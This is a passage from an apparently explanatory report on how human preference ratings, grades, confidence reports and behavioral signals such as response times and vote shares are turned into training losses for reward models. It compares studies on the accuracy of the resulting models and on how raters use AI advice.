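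The losses also handle disagreement differently. Suppose raters judge 100 nearly identical pairs and 75 of them favor the same kind of answer. The plain loss is lowest at a score gap of log 3 (about 1.1), and so is the scaled loss if every verdict has the same grade. With a margin of 3 on every verdict, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 3.7, which implies a 98% chance of winning instead of the 75% observed. This inflation may explain the extreme scores in Llama 2's reward model.

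The scaled loss changes the reward gap between the two answers when the two sides give different grades. If 75 of 100 raters grade their preference 3 and the other 25 grade theirs 1, the weights are 225 and 25, and the gap settles at log 9, as if 90% of raters had agreed. This is arguably right as a measure of preference strength, since a mild objection counts for less than a strong one, but it overstates how often raters would choose the majority's answer.

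### The recipes and the medicines

The earlier examples of the misspelled recipe and the two medicine doses show which loss suits which kind of answer. Say the rater is 99% sure that the clean recipe is slightly better, but can only guess which dose is the safe one. If both pairs start with equal scores, the push toward the rater's choice is:

| Loss | Recipes (slightly better, 99% sure) | Medicines (much better, a guess) |
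|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Scaled | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Soft label | 0.49 | 0 |

The margin and scaled losses give the guess the most influence on the model. If the rater guessed wrong, they train the model more strongly to treat the dangerous dose as the better answer. These losses suit ratings of preference strength, but are safe only when the verdicts are reliable. Llama 3's filter has the same weakness, because it would keep the guess about the medicines and discard the certain verdict about the recipes.

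The soft-label loss suits confidence ratings, and the model correctly learns nothing from the guess, but the loss is a poor measure of how strong a preference is. At 99% confidence, it pulls the recipes' scores toward a gap of log 99, or about 4.6, which would treat a spelling mistake as a severe flaw. The Bradley–Terry formula equates certainty about the winner with a wide gap in value, so a single number can't express one without implying the other.

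This problem gets worse when the form doesn't tell raters whether to report their confidence or the size of the difference. Suppose half of the "slightly better" labels come from raters who saw a small but obvious difference and are right 98% of the time, and the other half come from unsure raters who are right 62% of the time. A developer who checks the label's accuracy finds 80% and trains every such pair toward a gap of log 4, about 1.4. The correct soft-label targets are 3.9 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. A developer who instead reads the label as strength gives both groups a small margin, although some of the unsure raters may have been comparing two very different doses. No loss function can correct either error, because the form didn't record which raters were unsure.

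### The same labels, three losses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of using grades on the same data. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers. They first rated each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Then they chose the better one, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

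The researchers averaged the grades as for HelpSteer3, but dropped the 10% of pairs on which even the three most similar grades were far apart. They also dropped the roughly 22% of remaining pairs whose grades averaged to zero because raters disagreed about the winner. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count more. The training set had 6,766 pairs.

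They then trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model with each loss and tested each model on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to score the better of two answers higher. In a second round, they started from a model already trained to predict the 1-to-5 helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | Overall | Hard chat questions | Safety | Reasoning | Overall, after helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
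| Plain | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss scored highest in both rounds, about one point above the plain loss, while the margin loss made little difference. The one-point lead is small, since chance alone can move a single score by about that much on a test of this size. The plain loss scored highest of the three on reasoning.

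The advantage was even harder to see in finished chatbots. Wang and colleagues trained chatbots directly on the pairs with a version of each loss. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the chatbots scored 52.8 with the plain loss, 52.6 with the margin and 52.9 with scaling, with margins of error of almost three points. A chatbot trained with a different algorithm and the best reward model scored 85.0. A developer would gain far more from choosing the right algorithm than from using the grades.

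A model trained only on the dataset's 1-to-5 helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, about as well as the best model trained from scratch on graded comparisons, so a grade may add little if raters already score each answer separately. The raters' written reasons were even less useful for training. Models trained to write out those reasons before choosing scored 88.1, while models of the same type trained only on the choice scored 90.0. Having to explain a choice may still make raters think harder, as the research on thinking aloud suggests.

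The researchers removed the pairs on which raters disagreed before comparing the losses, which limits what the scores can show. A measure of doubt should matter most for those pairs, so the comparison shows only what preference strength adds once most of the doubt is gone.

The other limit is that every rater gave grades. Wang and colleagues ruled out ties in the hope that raters would look more closely at small differences. That may have worked, or grading may have made the verdicts worse, as merged response scales did in the experiments with dots. If grading had lowered every rater's accuracy by two points, all three reward models would have learned from the same less accurate verdicts, and the scaled loss could still have come out a point ahead.

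### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Someone has to choose the values of m and p. Llama 2's developers, for example, tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the raters' answers don't show that "significantly better" is three times as much as "slightly better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the spacing between grades from the data using ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories.

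The method treats each grade as a band of reward gaps and learns the cut-points between bands. For example, the cut-points might be 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with −0.5, −1.5 and −3 for pairs where the second answer wins. If d is the first answer's reward minus the second's, the probability that a rater gives a certain grade or a lower one is σ(upper cut-point − d), where σ is the logistic function. At a gap of 1, the probability of "better" or lower is σ(3 − 1) = 88.1%, and the probability of "slightly better" or lower is σ(1.5 − 1) = 62.2%. The probability of exactly "better" is the difference, 25.8%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the rater gave.

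For a pair graded "better", the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is 2.25, the middle of the band. As with a soft label, training therefore moves the scores closer together when the gap is too wide for the grade. The top grade is the only one for which widening the gap always lowers the loss.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on two benchmarks, which gives 12 combinations. The version with mirrored cut-points had the best average in 7 of them. Averaged over all 12, the scores are:

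| Loss | Average score | Best of the three older losses in |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, mirrored cut-points | 71.1% | |
| Scaled | 69.4% | 5 of 12 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 4 of 12 |
| Soft label | 66.8% | 3 of 12 |

The ranking of the older losses changed with the model and the data. With HelpSteer2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the margin loss scored 80.2% on RewardBench and the scaled loss 75.7%, the reverse of the order Wang and colleagues found with a larger Llama model. The scaled loss's one-point lead in their experiment is therefore weak evidence that it is better in general. The soft label's poor result is also weak evidence about confidence, because its probabilities came from grades of preference strength.

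These averages compare different ways of using the grades. To test whether using them helps at all, Afsharrad and colleagues' analysis of mistakes includes a model trained with a plain loss, which ignores the grades. With Llama and HelpSteer2, that model made 433 mistakes on RewardBench, while the one trained with the ordinal loss made 282, or 35% fewer. This benefit is much larger than the one Wang and colleagues found, though it comes from a single model and dataset.

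The mistakes were also smaller, with the average gap in favor of the wrong answer falling from 3.83 to 0.50. A chatbot trained on the scores would then gain less from the reward model's mistakes. But part of the drop may come from a difference in scale. The ordinal method penalizes large cut-points, which can keep all the scores close together, while the plain loss lets them spread. Dividing each mistake by the model's typical gap would make the comparison fair.

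The model also learned to predict the grades themselves, with modest success. On 448 new pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. Based on the grades in HelpSteer2 as a whole, always predicting zero would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one step about 55% of the time. The older losses did worse than that, even with cut-points fitted to their scores.

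In another test, the researchers shifted labels by one grade to imitate raters who use the scale too generously or too strictly. Performance barely changed, even when they shifted every label, because the cut-points adapted. This helps if all the raters misread the scale in the same way, but not if each has a different idea of what "much better" means, since the model learns one set of cut-points for everyone.

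The ordinal method also can't separate the strength of a preference from the rater's doubt about it. Raters use its middle band both when two answers are about equally good and when they are unsure which is better. An unsure rater would therefore train the reward model to give the safe and the dangerous dose similar scores.

### A separate number for noise

In principle, a loss with two numbers can avoid this. Khorasani and colleagues built one for direct preference optimization, or DPO, which skips the reward model and trains the chatbot itself on the pairs. In DPO, the gap d measures how much more the chatbot has come to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one since training began. Their loss uses the grade as a margin m and adds a noise scale q for each prompt:

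Loss = −log σ((d − m) / q)

The grade sets how wide the gap should be, and the noise level, q, sets how strongly training enforces it. When the gap equals the margin, the push to widen it is 1 if q is 0.5 and 0.25 if q is 2. Once the gap is two points wider than the margin, the push for the low-noise prompt is only 0.04, so training nearly stops there. The recipes could have a small margin and low noise, and the medicines a large margin and high noise. Another version tested, (d / q) − m, requires a wider gap on noisy prompts, but it did slightly worse with the larger model.

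Khorasani and colleagues estimated q from chatbot results, not from raters' reports. They trained five preliminary chatbots, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measured the gaps on the remaining fifth. They then trained a small network to predict from the prompt whether gaps tend to fall short of their margins. They caution that q may reflect unclear prompts or hard tasks, but also errors by the preliminary chatbots that are unrelated to the raters.

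They also proved when the comparisons for one prompt are enough to determine its noise, assuming the margins are known. A single pair is never enough, and all but one of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 have only one pair. In HelpSteer3, only 12 of 22,756 prompts meet the condition. This is a good argument for asking raters how sure they are, because for nearly all of these prompts the existing comparisons can't determine the noise.

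The results show how much of the benefit comes from the grades. A separate reward model compared each chatbot's answers to 800 prompts from HelpSteer3 with those of a chatbot trained by ordinary DPO. Some versions also divided each answer's score by its length, since long answers otherwise distort the gaps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Method | Uses grades | Learned noise scale | Adjusts for length | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
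|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin only | Yes | No | No | 54.8% |
| Margin and noise | Yes | Yes | No | 55.8% |
| Margin and length | Yes | No | Yes | 56.6% |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | 65.3% |
| SimPO, an existing method | No | No | Yes | 58.9% |

The grades alone gave a small advantage, with a 95% interval of 51.4% to 58.2% for the win rate. With a smaller model, the same method was about even, winning 50.6% of the time. SimPO, which ignores the grades, beat every version except the full one. The large gain appeared only when the learned noise scale and the length adjustment were combined.

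The full method also did best when a different AI judge compared the chatbots' answers to another set of instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. After a correction for length, it won 21.6% of comparisons, against 17.8% without the noise scale and 16.4% for ordinary DPO. Each result comes from one training run, and the five preliminary chatbots add a good deal of computing. Still, treating strength and noise as separate quantities seems more promising than looking for a better way to use strength alone.

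### Asking something else

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) suggests replacing grades with a relative judgment, in which raters look at two pairs of outputs and say which pair they have the stronger preference in. Raters then don't need a shared scale, which helps because people who agree about the winner often give different grades. In training, the model's current gap on the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger one.

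One version predicted preferences about eight percentage points more accurately than its nearest competitor, and it beat a method that had the exact margins. But it became more accurate on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones, and another way of choosing the pairs produced better chatbots. Chittepu and colleagues used scores from AI models to determine which preference was stronger, so the result doesn't show how well people would make that judgment. A human rater would have to keep four answers in mind, which could take longer than choosing a grade.

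Preference strength can also be estimated without asking raters. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculated it for existing data. On the strongest preferences, a margin alone helped only slightly, while a margin combined with soft labels worked well. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) infers from plain choices how much strength varies across a dataset, and reports a gain of 11.2 points over DPO with one small model. When Khorasani and colleagues ran a version of this method on HelpSteer3 with the 8-billion-parameter model, it won 48.1% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, a difference that could be due to chance.

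A separate confidence field would give developers a value of p for each verdict. On *PADMÉ*'s three-key scale, for example, the middle key would mean p = 0.75, halfway between a coin toss and certainty.

Developers would have to correct overconfident numbers before using them as soft labels. The blood-cell novices were right about two-thirds of the time when they said 90%. A soft label of 0.9 trains the model toward a reward gap of log 9, or 2.2, while a label of two-thirds trains it toward log 2, or 0.7. Without correction, their overconfidence would roughly triple the gap the model learns. Resolution also matters, because Ben's constant 70% would give every pair the same target gap of 0.85, while Chloe's verdicts would give a gap of 2.2 when she is confident and 0 when she is guessing.

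Whether a grade or confidence field is worth including also depends on what else raters could do with the time. Llama 2's reward model was still improving as its developers added comparisons. If the extra question makes each comparison take 10% longer, it has to improve the reward model more than a 10% increase in plain comparisons would. A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters to two groups with the same total paid hours, asking only one group the extra question, and training a reward model on each group's data. Comparing the models would account for any effect of the question on the verdicts, as well as the value of the answers and the time they took.

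## Measuring a rater's certainty without asking

A platform could infer certainty from raters' behavior instead of asking about it. When one answer is clearly better, raters tend to decide faster, agree with one another more, and be more likely to give the same verdict a second time. Since these measures don't add a question to the form, they can't change verdicts the way a confidence question might.

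For the same reason, research on these signals can't show whether asking for confidence changes verdicts. It is still relevant to the other two questions, because it provides a baseline for judging a confidence field. The field is worth raters' time only if it gives developers information they couldn't get more easily from raters' behavior.

### What response times could add

The drift-diffusion model explains why decision time could be informative. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies it to comparisons of AI answers by setting the drift rate equal to the gap in value between the two answers. In the model, with the boundaries one unit apart, the chance of choosing the better answer is σ(gap) and the average decision time is tanh(gap / 2) / (2 × gap).

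| Gap in value | Better answer chosen | Decision time, compared with a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 65% |
| 5 | 99% | 43% |

Ten verdicts on a pair are too few for a developer to tell a 95% preference from a 99% one, but decisions take about a third less time at 99%. In the model, the average choice (counted as +½ or −½) divided by the average decision time gives the exact strength of the preference.

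The time recorded for a real rater also includes reading. If two long answers take a minute to read and five seconds to decide between, most of the variation in the recorded time is unrelated to the gap in quality between them.

### How ResponseRank uses the times

A slow reader may need 60 seconds for an obvious choice and a fast reader 30 seconds for a hard one, so ranking response times across all raters would mostly reflect reading speed. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, deals with this by using only the order of the times, and only within groups of similar comparisons. With real data, they grouped comparisons by rater and text length.

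Within each group, the method ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest and treats the fastest as the strongest preference. It then adds an anchor with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom. Suppose one rater decided three comparisons in 20, 35 and 60 seconds, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the reward model's score gaps for them. Plackett–Luce, a standard model of rankings, gives the observed order this probability:

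P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + e^s₃ + 1) × e^s₃ / (e^s₃ + 1)

Each factor is the probability of picking the right comparison as the strongest of those left, and the 1 is the anchor's term, e⁰. The loss is −log P, so training pushes every gap above zero, which makes the model's preferences match the rater's, and puts the gaps in the same order as the times. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to its last factor, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability.

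If the model's gaps are 2, 1 and 0.5, the loss is 1.70. If they are reversed, so that the slowest comparison has the widest gap, the loss is 3.58. The plain loss is 0.91 in both cases because it doesn't depend on which comparison has which gap.

Like the margin loss, this loss treats every verdict as correct. If a rater clicks carelessly after five seconds, that comparison goes to the top of the ranking.

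### Simulated raters and real ones

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on five groups of simulated raters that worked at very different speeds. They trained each reward model on 50 comparisons and measured how often it correctly predicted new choices.

| Simulated raters | Plain loss | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, exact times | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
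| Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% |
| Drift-diffusion choices and times | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

ResponseRank matched the plain loss with 61% to 83% of the data. Without the grouping, using response times made the model worse than ignoring them. The gain was smallest for the simulated drift-diffusion raters, which are probably the most like people.

The real data came from MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people compared pairs of AI answers, with four people per pair. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model 30 times with each signal and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark used to compare losses for graded preferences.

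| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Stated strength, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6 |

Response time did no better than a random order, and both were about five points worse than the plain loss. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the form explains response time's poor result, because MultiPref's raters also had to grade the strength of each preference, judge qualities such as truthfulness and give reasons, and the recorded time includes all of these tasks. If so, adding a confidence field could also make response time a poor measure of certainty, unless the platform separately logs when the rater gives the verdict.

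Using stated strength gained 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The test was also weak, because a third of the comparisons could not be paired with one of a different strength from the same rater and so contributed only a plain verdict.

Agreement was the only signal that clearly helped. The model trained with it matched the model trained with the plain loss using about 30% fewer pairs, but it needed four verdicts per pair, while the plain model used one, chosen at random. In total, it used about 2.8 times as many verdicts. The researchers didn't train a plain model on all four verdicts, so part of the gain may come from having more verdicts rather than from ranking them.

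The agreement score, the most useful "behavioral" signal in the experiment, was partly a self-report because it depended on whether raters said their preference was "clear" or "slight". A clear preference counts as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, with votes for the other answer subtracted. Four clear votes for the same answer score 1, and four slight ones score 0.5.

### From votes to a soft label

The simplest way to use several raters is to count their votes. If seven out of ten choose B, the soft label for B is 0.7, which can go straight into the soft-label loss. Developers can often do this without collecting new data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, built soft labels from MultiPref and the HelpSteer datasets, which already had several raters per pair.

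Small panels give rough labels, though. If 80% of all possible raters would choose B, three raters picked at random will be unanimous 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), and the label will then indicate complete certainty.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how many votes per item a model needs to learn how people's opinions split. The data were 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 people's judgments of whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained models on labels from 3 to 100 of these votes per pair. About ten votes per pair gave most of the improvement in matching the overall split of opinion, but models needed 20 to 50 to learn which pairs people disagree about.

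Label smoothing is an alternative that needs no extra ratings. It adds the same amount of doubt to every label, like replacing Chloe's answers with Ben's constant 70%. Smoothing improved the match to people's votes, but the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as with plain majority labels. The correlation reached 0.64 with all 100 votes.

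*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found something similar in ratings of how severe cyberbullying comments are, with five labels per comment. A correction with just 12 parameters, applied to a model trained on majority labels, cut its Brier score against the raters' votes from 0.294 to 0.144. Training on the full votes brought the score to 0.137. So developers can fix most of a model's overconfidence with a small correction, as they could with Ana's. But to find out which items are doubtful, they need votes or a confidence field for each item.

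With a fixed number of votes, it may still be better to collect one vote on each of many comparisons than several on each of fewer. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained autoraters, AI models that judge answers in place of people, to state the share of raters who would prefer answer B. One version learned from 5,000 comparisons with ten votes each, and another from 50,000 comparisons with one vote each. The second version earned a higher reward for a lower Brier score, so its best strategy was to state the true share, even though no comparison had more than one vote.

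A 9-billion-parameter model did better when trained on single votes than on shares from ten votes. Its average squared error against the vote shares was 0.076 rather than 0.097, and it agreed with the majority 87% of the time rather than 83%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of comparisons. But the two versions also used different training methods, reinforcement learning for the single votes and imitation for the shares, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

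The votes came from the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash, not from people, with a randomly chosen persona for each vote. In a test on 1,000 comparisons with three human judges each, the single-vote version agreed with the human majority 73% of the time, but the test didn't compare that version's probabilities with how the humans had split.

### Fifty-one votes or six stated probabilities

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues had 2,571 people sort 10,000 tiny, blurry pictures into ten categories, such as "frog" and "truck", to create the CIFAR-10H dataset. Each picture got about 51 votes. Image classifiers trained on the share of votes for each category were slightly more accurate than those trained on single labels (84.5% against 83.5% on similar pictures, and 51.4% against 49.4% on the least similar ones). The classifiers trained on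 vote shares were also much less confident when they were wrong.

Votes don't record how sure each rater is. If everyone is 51% sure that a picture is a frog, everyone votes "frog", and the label looks certain. To fix this, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked 248 people to name the most likely category and its probability, optionally a second category with its probability, and any categories they could rule out. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, covers 1,000 pictures, mostly the ones CIFAR-10H's voters had disagreed about most.

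Classifiers trained on probabilities from about six people per picture were roughly as good as those trained on 51 votes. But giving probabilities took each person a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a vote. That adds up to 192 seconds of work per picture for the probabilities and 92 for the votes. Asking for probabilities therefore required fewer raters but more time, which could still be worthwhile where suitable raters are scarce, as in medicine.

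Much of the benefit may not have come from the numbers. The researchers also trained classifiers on labels that kept only each person's top two categories and weighted them equally. They estimated that collecting only those two choices would take 77 seconds per picture. These classifiers scored 1.30 on the log penalty against CIFAR-10H's votes, compared with 1.28 for classifiers trained on the full set of answers, a difference well within the margin of error. This shortcut doesn't work when a rater compares two AI answers, because the second choice is always the other answer.

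CIFAR-10S can't show whether stating probabilities changed people's verdicts. Its participants picked the official category 84% of the time, compared with 95% for CIFAR-10H's participants, but the CIFAR-10S participants also saw harder pictures, and its researchers were less strict about removing inaccurate people.

### Do raters know what they chose?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if their choice was reversed. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After ten of the choices, Wu showed the worker one of the two answers on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the answer the worker had rejected.

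The workers objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, and 39 people missed all four of their swaps. One worker had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. When given the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% probably overstates how little people remembered. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the reason they gave fitted the answer they had chosen, and only 21% of the reasons clearly drew on the one swapped in. Most of the rest were too vague to match to either. Some people may have noticed that something was off but not said so. The swap also came after the choice, so the 91% doesn't measure how many verdicts were wrong.

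Still, the result is a reason to be careful with anything raters report about a choice they have already made. If people can defend a verdict they never gave, a fluent explanation is poor evidence that they had a reason when they chose, and a later rating of how sure they were might be partly invented too. Wu didn't collect confidence ratings, so we can't tell from the experiment how reliable they are. In the experiments with dots and colors, ratings given immediately after each choice did distinguish correct choices from wrong ones.

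Wu also trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons after reversing some of the labels. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. For the smaller of two models, reversing the small-gap pairs changed which answer the model favored on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the large-gap pairs. Reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves nothing to learn, changed it on 44%.

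This is surprising because misranking two nearly equal answers seems harmless. It may happen partly because a reward model soon separates the clear pairs and then learns little more from them, while the close pairs continue to affect its training. But a reversed label on a clear pair also causes a large update in the wrong direction, so this can't fully explain the result, which comes from one dataset.

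If it holds up, knowing which pairs are close is very useful, because a second opinion on those pairs would prevent the most damage. It would also help explain why the summarization researchers' reward model got worse when they removed low-confidence labels, since a model may have the most to learn from close pairs. Developers can't count on noticing the damage afterwards. When Wu reversed 30% of labels at random, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 4.5 points.

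In that experiment, the reward gap determined which pairs counted as close, so the result doesn't show that raters could have identified those pairs themselves. Wu found that AI judges accepted a false account of their choice more readily when their preference was weak, but doesn't report whether the same was true of people.

### Asking the same thing twice

A platform can check stability more directly by repeating a comparison. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines repeats and near-repeats in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In one, a person rated the same exchange ("Hello" followed by an offer of help) on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100. In the other, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.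 One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor.

Dropping inconsistent raters changes the results as well as the amount of noise. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that inconsistent raters tend to be permissive. The pattern may also be partly a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Nobody has tested whether the filtered ratings train a better reward model.

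Consistency also can't show whether two raters are answering different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, and both can be perfectly consistent. A rater who always prefers the longer answer can be perfectly consistent too.

### What each signal costs and where it fails

| Signal | Extra cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Almost none | Slow reading looks like doubt, and a careless click looks like certainty |
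| Share of votes | Roughly 10 to 50 verdicts per comparison for a precise label | A shared error looks like certainty, and a disagreement about values looks like noise |
| Repeated comparisons | One more verdict per repeat | A fixed bias looks like a sound judgment |

All three signals can fail at once. Suppose ten raters compare the two explanations of the moon illusion, and all of them quickly choose the longer one, even though its science is wrong. They would choose it again next week. The signals would all suggest that the comparison was easy and the raters were certain. A confidence field would help only if some raters felt a doubt that didn't show in their verdicts, as the people who were 51% sure of the frog did.

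Split votes are a better reason to ask raters for their confidence. Suppose ten raters divide five to five over whether an answer about a politician is fair. They may all be certain but disagree about what fairness requires, so more votes won't settle the matter and the developer has to decide whose standard to follow. Or they may all be guessing because they don't know the politician's record, so one well-informed rater would be more useful than all ten. The soft label is 0.5 either way, and slow decisions wouldn't distinguish a hard question of values from a hard question of fact. Stated confidence would be near 100% if the raters were certain and near 50% if they were guessing. Even then, five people who are sure a false claim is true and five who are sure it is false would produce the same result as a clash of values, so the developer would still have to check the facts.

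## Stating one's own confidence before seeing AI advice

A rater who is unsure of a verdict can get a second opinion from an AI system, and then has to decide whose answer to keep. Researchers call accepting a wrong AI answer over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one under-reliance. To study both, they have people answer a question, state their confidence, see an AI's suggestion and answer again.

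Nearly everyone in these experiments had to state their confidence, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether asking for it changes people's first answers. They provide better evidence about whether the stated number is informative and whether people use advice better once their confidence is more accurate.

### Two people with the same adviser

Ana, the overconfident rater from the earlier example, is right on 70 of 100 comparisons and always says she is 90% confident. Dan is right on 90 but always says he is 60% confident. Both get advice from the same AI, which is right on 80 of the comparisons and always displays 80% confidence. In this example, the AI's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, and when they disagree with it, they go with whichever answer has the higher stated confidence.

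| | Ana | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Right without help | 70 | 90 |
| Disagreements in which the AI is right | 24 | 8 |
| Disagreements in which the person is right | 14 | 18 |
| What the person does when they disagree | Keeps her answer | Takes the AI's answer |
| Right in the end | 70 | 80 |
| Right in the end, with accurate confidence | 80 | 90 |

Ana rejects good advice 24 times. Dan lets the AI correct 8 of his mistakes but gives up 18 right answers. The rule is sensible, but each of them ends up with 10 fewer right answers because the confidence numbers they put into it are wrong.

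Accurate confidence would only bring Ana up to the AI's level and leave Dan at his own. To do better than both the AI and themselves alone, raters need resolution, which Chloe has. She keeps the 50 answers she is 90% sure of, and 45 of them are right. She takes the AI's answers on the other 50, where she is guessing. If the AI is right on 80% of those too, she gets 85 right in total, compared with 70 for her alone and 80 for the AI.

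People tend to take an AI's advice more often when they are less confident in their own answer. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 people predicted from short texts whether stock prices would rise or fall. When the AI disagreed with them, they took its answer 42% of the time if they had been relatively unsure and 23% if they had been relatively sure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 cases in which 27 people disagreed with an AI. They took the AI's answer 82% of the time at the lowest of five confidence levels and 36% at the highest. Takayanagi and colleagues estimate that adjusting people's confidence could improve the joint performance of people and AI by nearly 50%. They didn't adjust anyone's confidence to test this, and assumed that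 confident people made less confident would accept advice as often as people who were unsure to begin with.

Ana's problem is much more common than Dan's. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, had 128 people make 20 predictions each and compared their average confidence with their accuracy. Of these people, 116 were overconfident by more than five percentage points and one was underconfident by that much. With only 20 predictions, chance can make a well-calibrated person look overconfident, but it would make as many people look underconfident.

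### Bad confidence and bad use of advice

Ma and colleagues used the same task in three experiments. Participants saw eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They stated their confidence on a slider from 50% to 100%. The AI was right in 15 of the 20 cases. Its confidence averaged 60% across ten of the 20, and it got six of those right. Across the other ten, its confidence averaged 90% and it got nine right.

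In the first experiment, with 94 people, those with a higher calibration error (ECE) made more mistakes both when the AI was right (rank correlation 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Ma and colleagues treat the first kind of mistake as under-reliance and the second as over-reliance. But they count every wrong final answer, including those where the person was wrong from the start and the AI agreed. Someone who is bad at predicting incomes will do badly on both measures, and probably on calibration too, so part of the correlation may reflect differences in skill. The researchers note that their measures depend on how well people do alone, and they don't claim that bad calibration caused the mistakes.

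Fifty of the participants also saw how confident the AI was. Compared with the other 44, they more often relied on the AI too little and less often relied on it too much, and their overall accuracy was no better.

### Three ways to correct people's confidence

The second experiment left out the AI and tested three remedies on 241 people. Each person made 10 practice predictions and then 20 that counted.

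| Group | People | What they did | Accuracy, compared with control | Calibration, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite-thinking | 57 | Before stating confidence, named facts that favored the other answer and the likeliest reason for being wrong | Better | Better |
| Betting | 67 | Bet up to ten coins on each prediction before stating confidence | Better | No clear difference |
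| Feedback | 55 | First made 20 extra predictions and learned after each one whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident | Better | Better |
| Control | 62 | Only made predictions and stated confidence | | |

Opposite-thinking worked, but people found it more mentally demanding and more complicated than the other conditions, and they tended to like it less. It also added two questions to every prediction. A lighter prompt might achieve something similar. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts on people who were writing with an AI's help. Having them check assumptions reduced over-reliance without adding to their mental load, although they thought "what if" questions helped more.

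Ma and colleagues suggest that betting failed to improve calibration because the coins, worth half a cent each, weren't motivating enough. The payoffs had a second flaw. Someone who has a probability p of being right and bets b coins gains b × (2p − 1) coins on average, so the best bet is the maximum of ten coins whenever p is above 50%, whether it is 55% or 95%. A person who understood this would have bet the maximum every time without thinking about confidence. Paying by the Brier score would have given people a reason to distinguish 55% from 95%.

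The control group also stated its confidence on every prediction, and it was the least accurate of the four. A confidence field may encourage some care by itself, but people took more when they also had to argue against themselves or risk a few coins. The control group was also the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the opposite-thinking and feedback groups rated theirs, so a platform can't find its miscalibrated raters by asking them.

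The feedback group's result is harder to interpret because its members made 20 more predictions than anyone else and saw the right answer to each. They may have learned as much about which occupations pay well as about their own confidence.

### What feedback did for joint decisions

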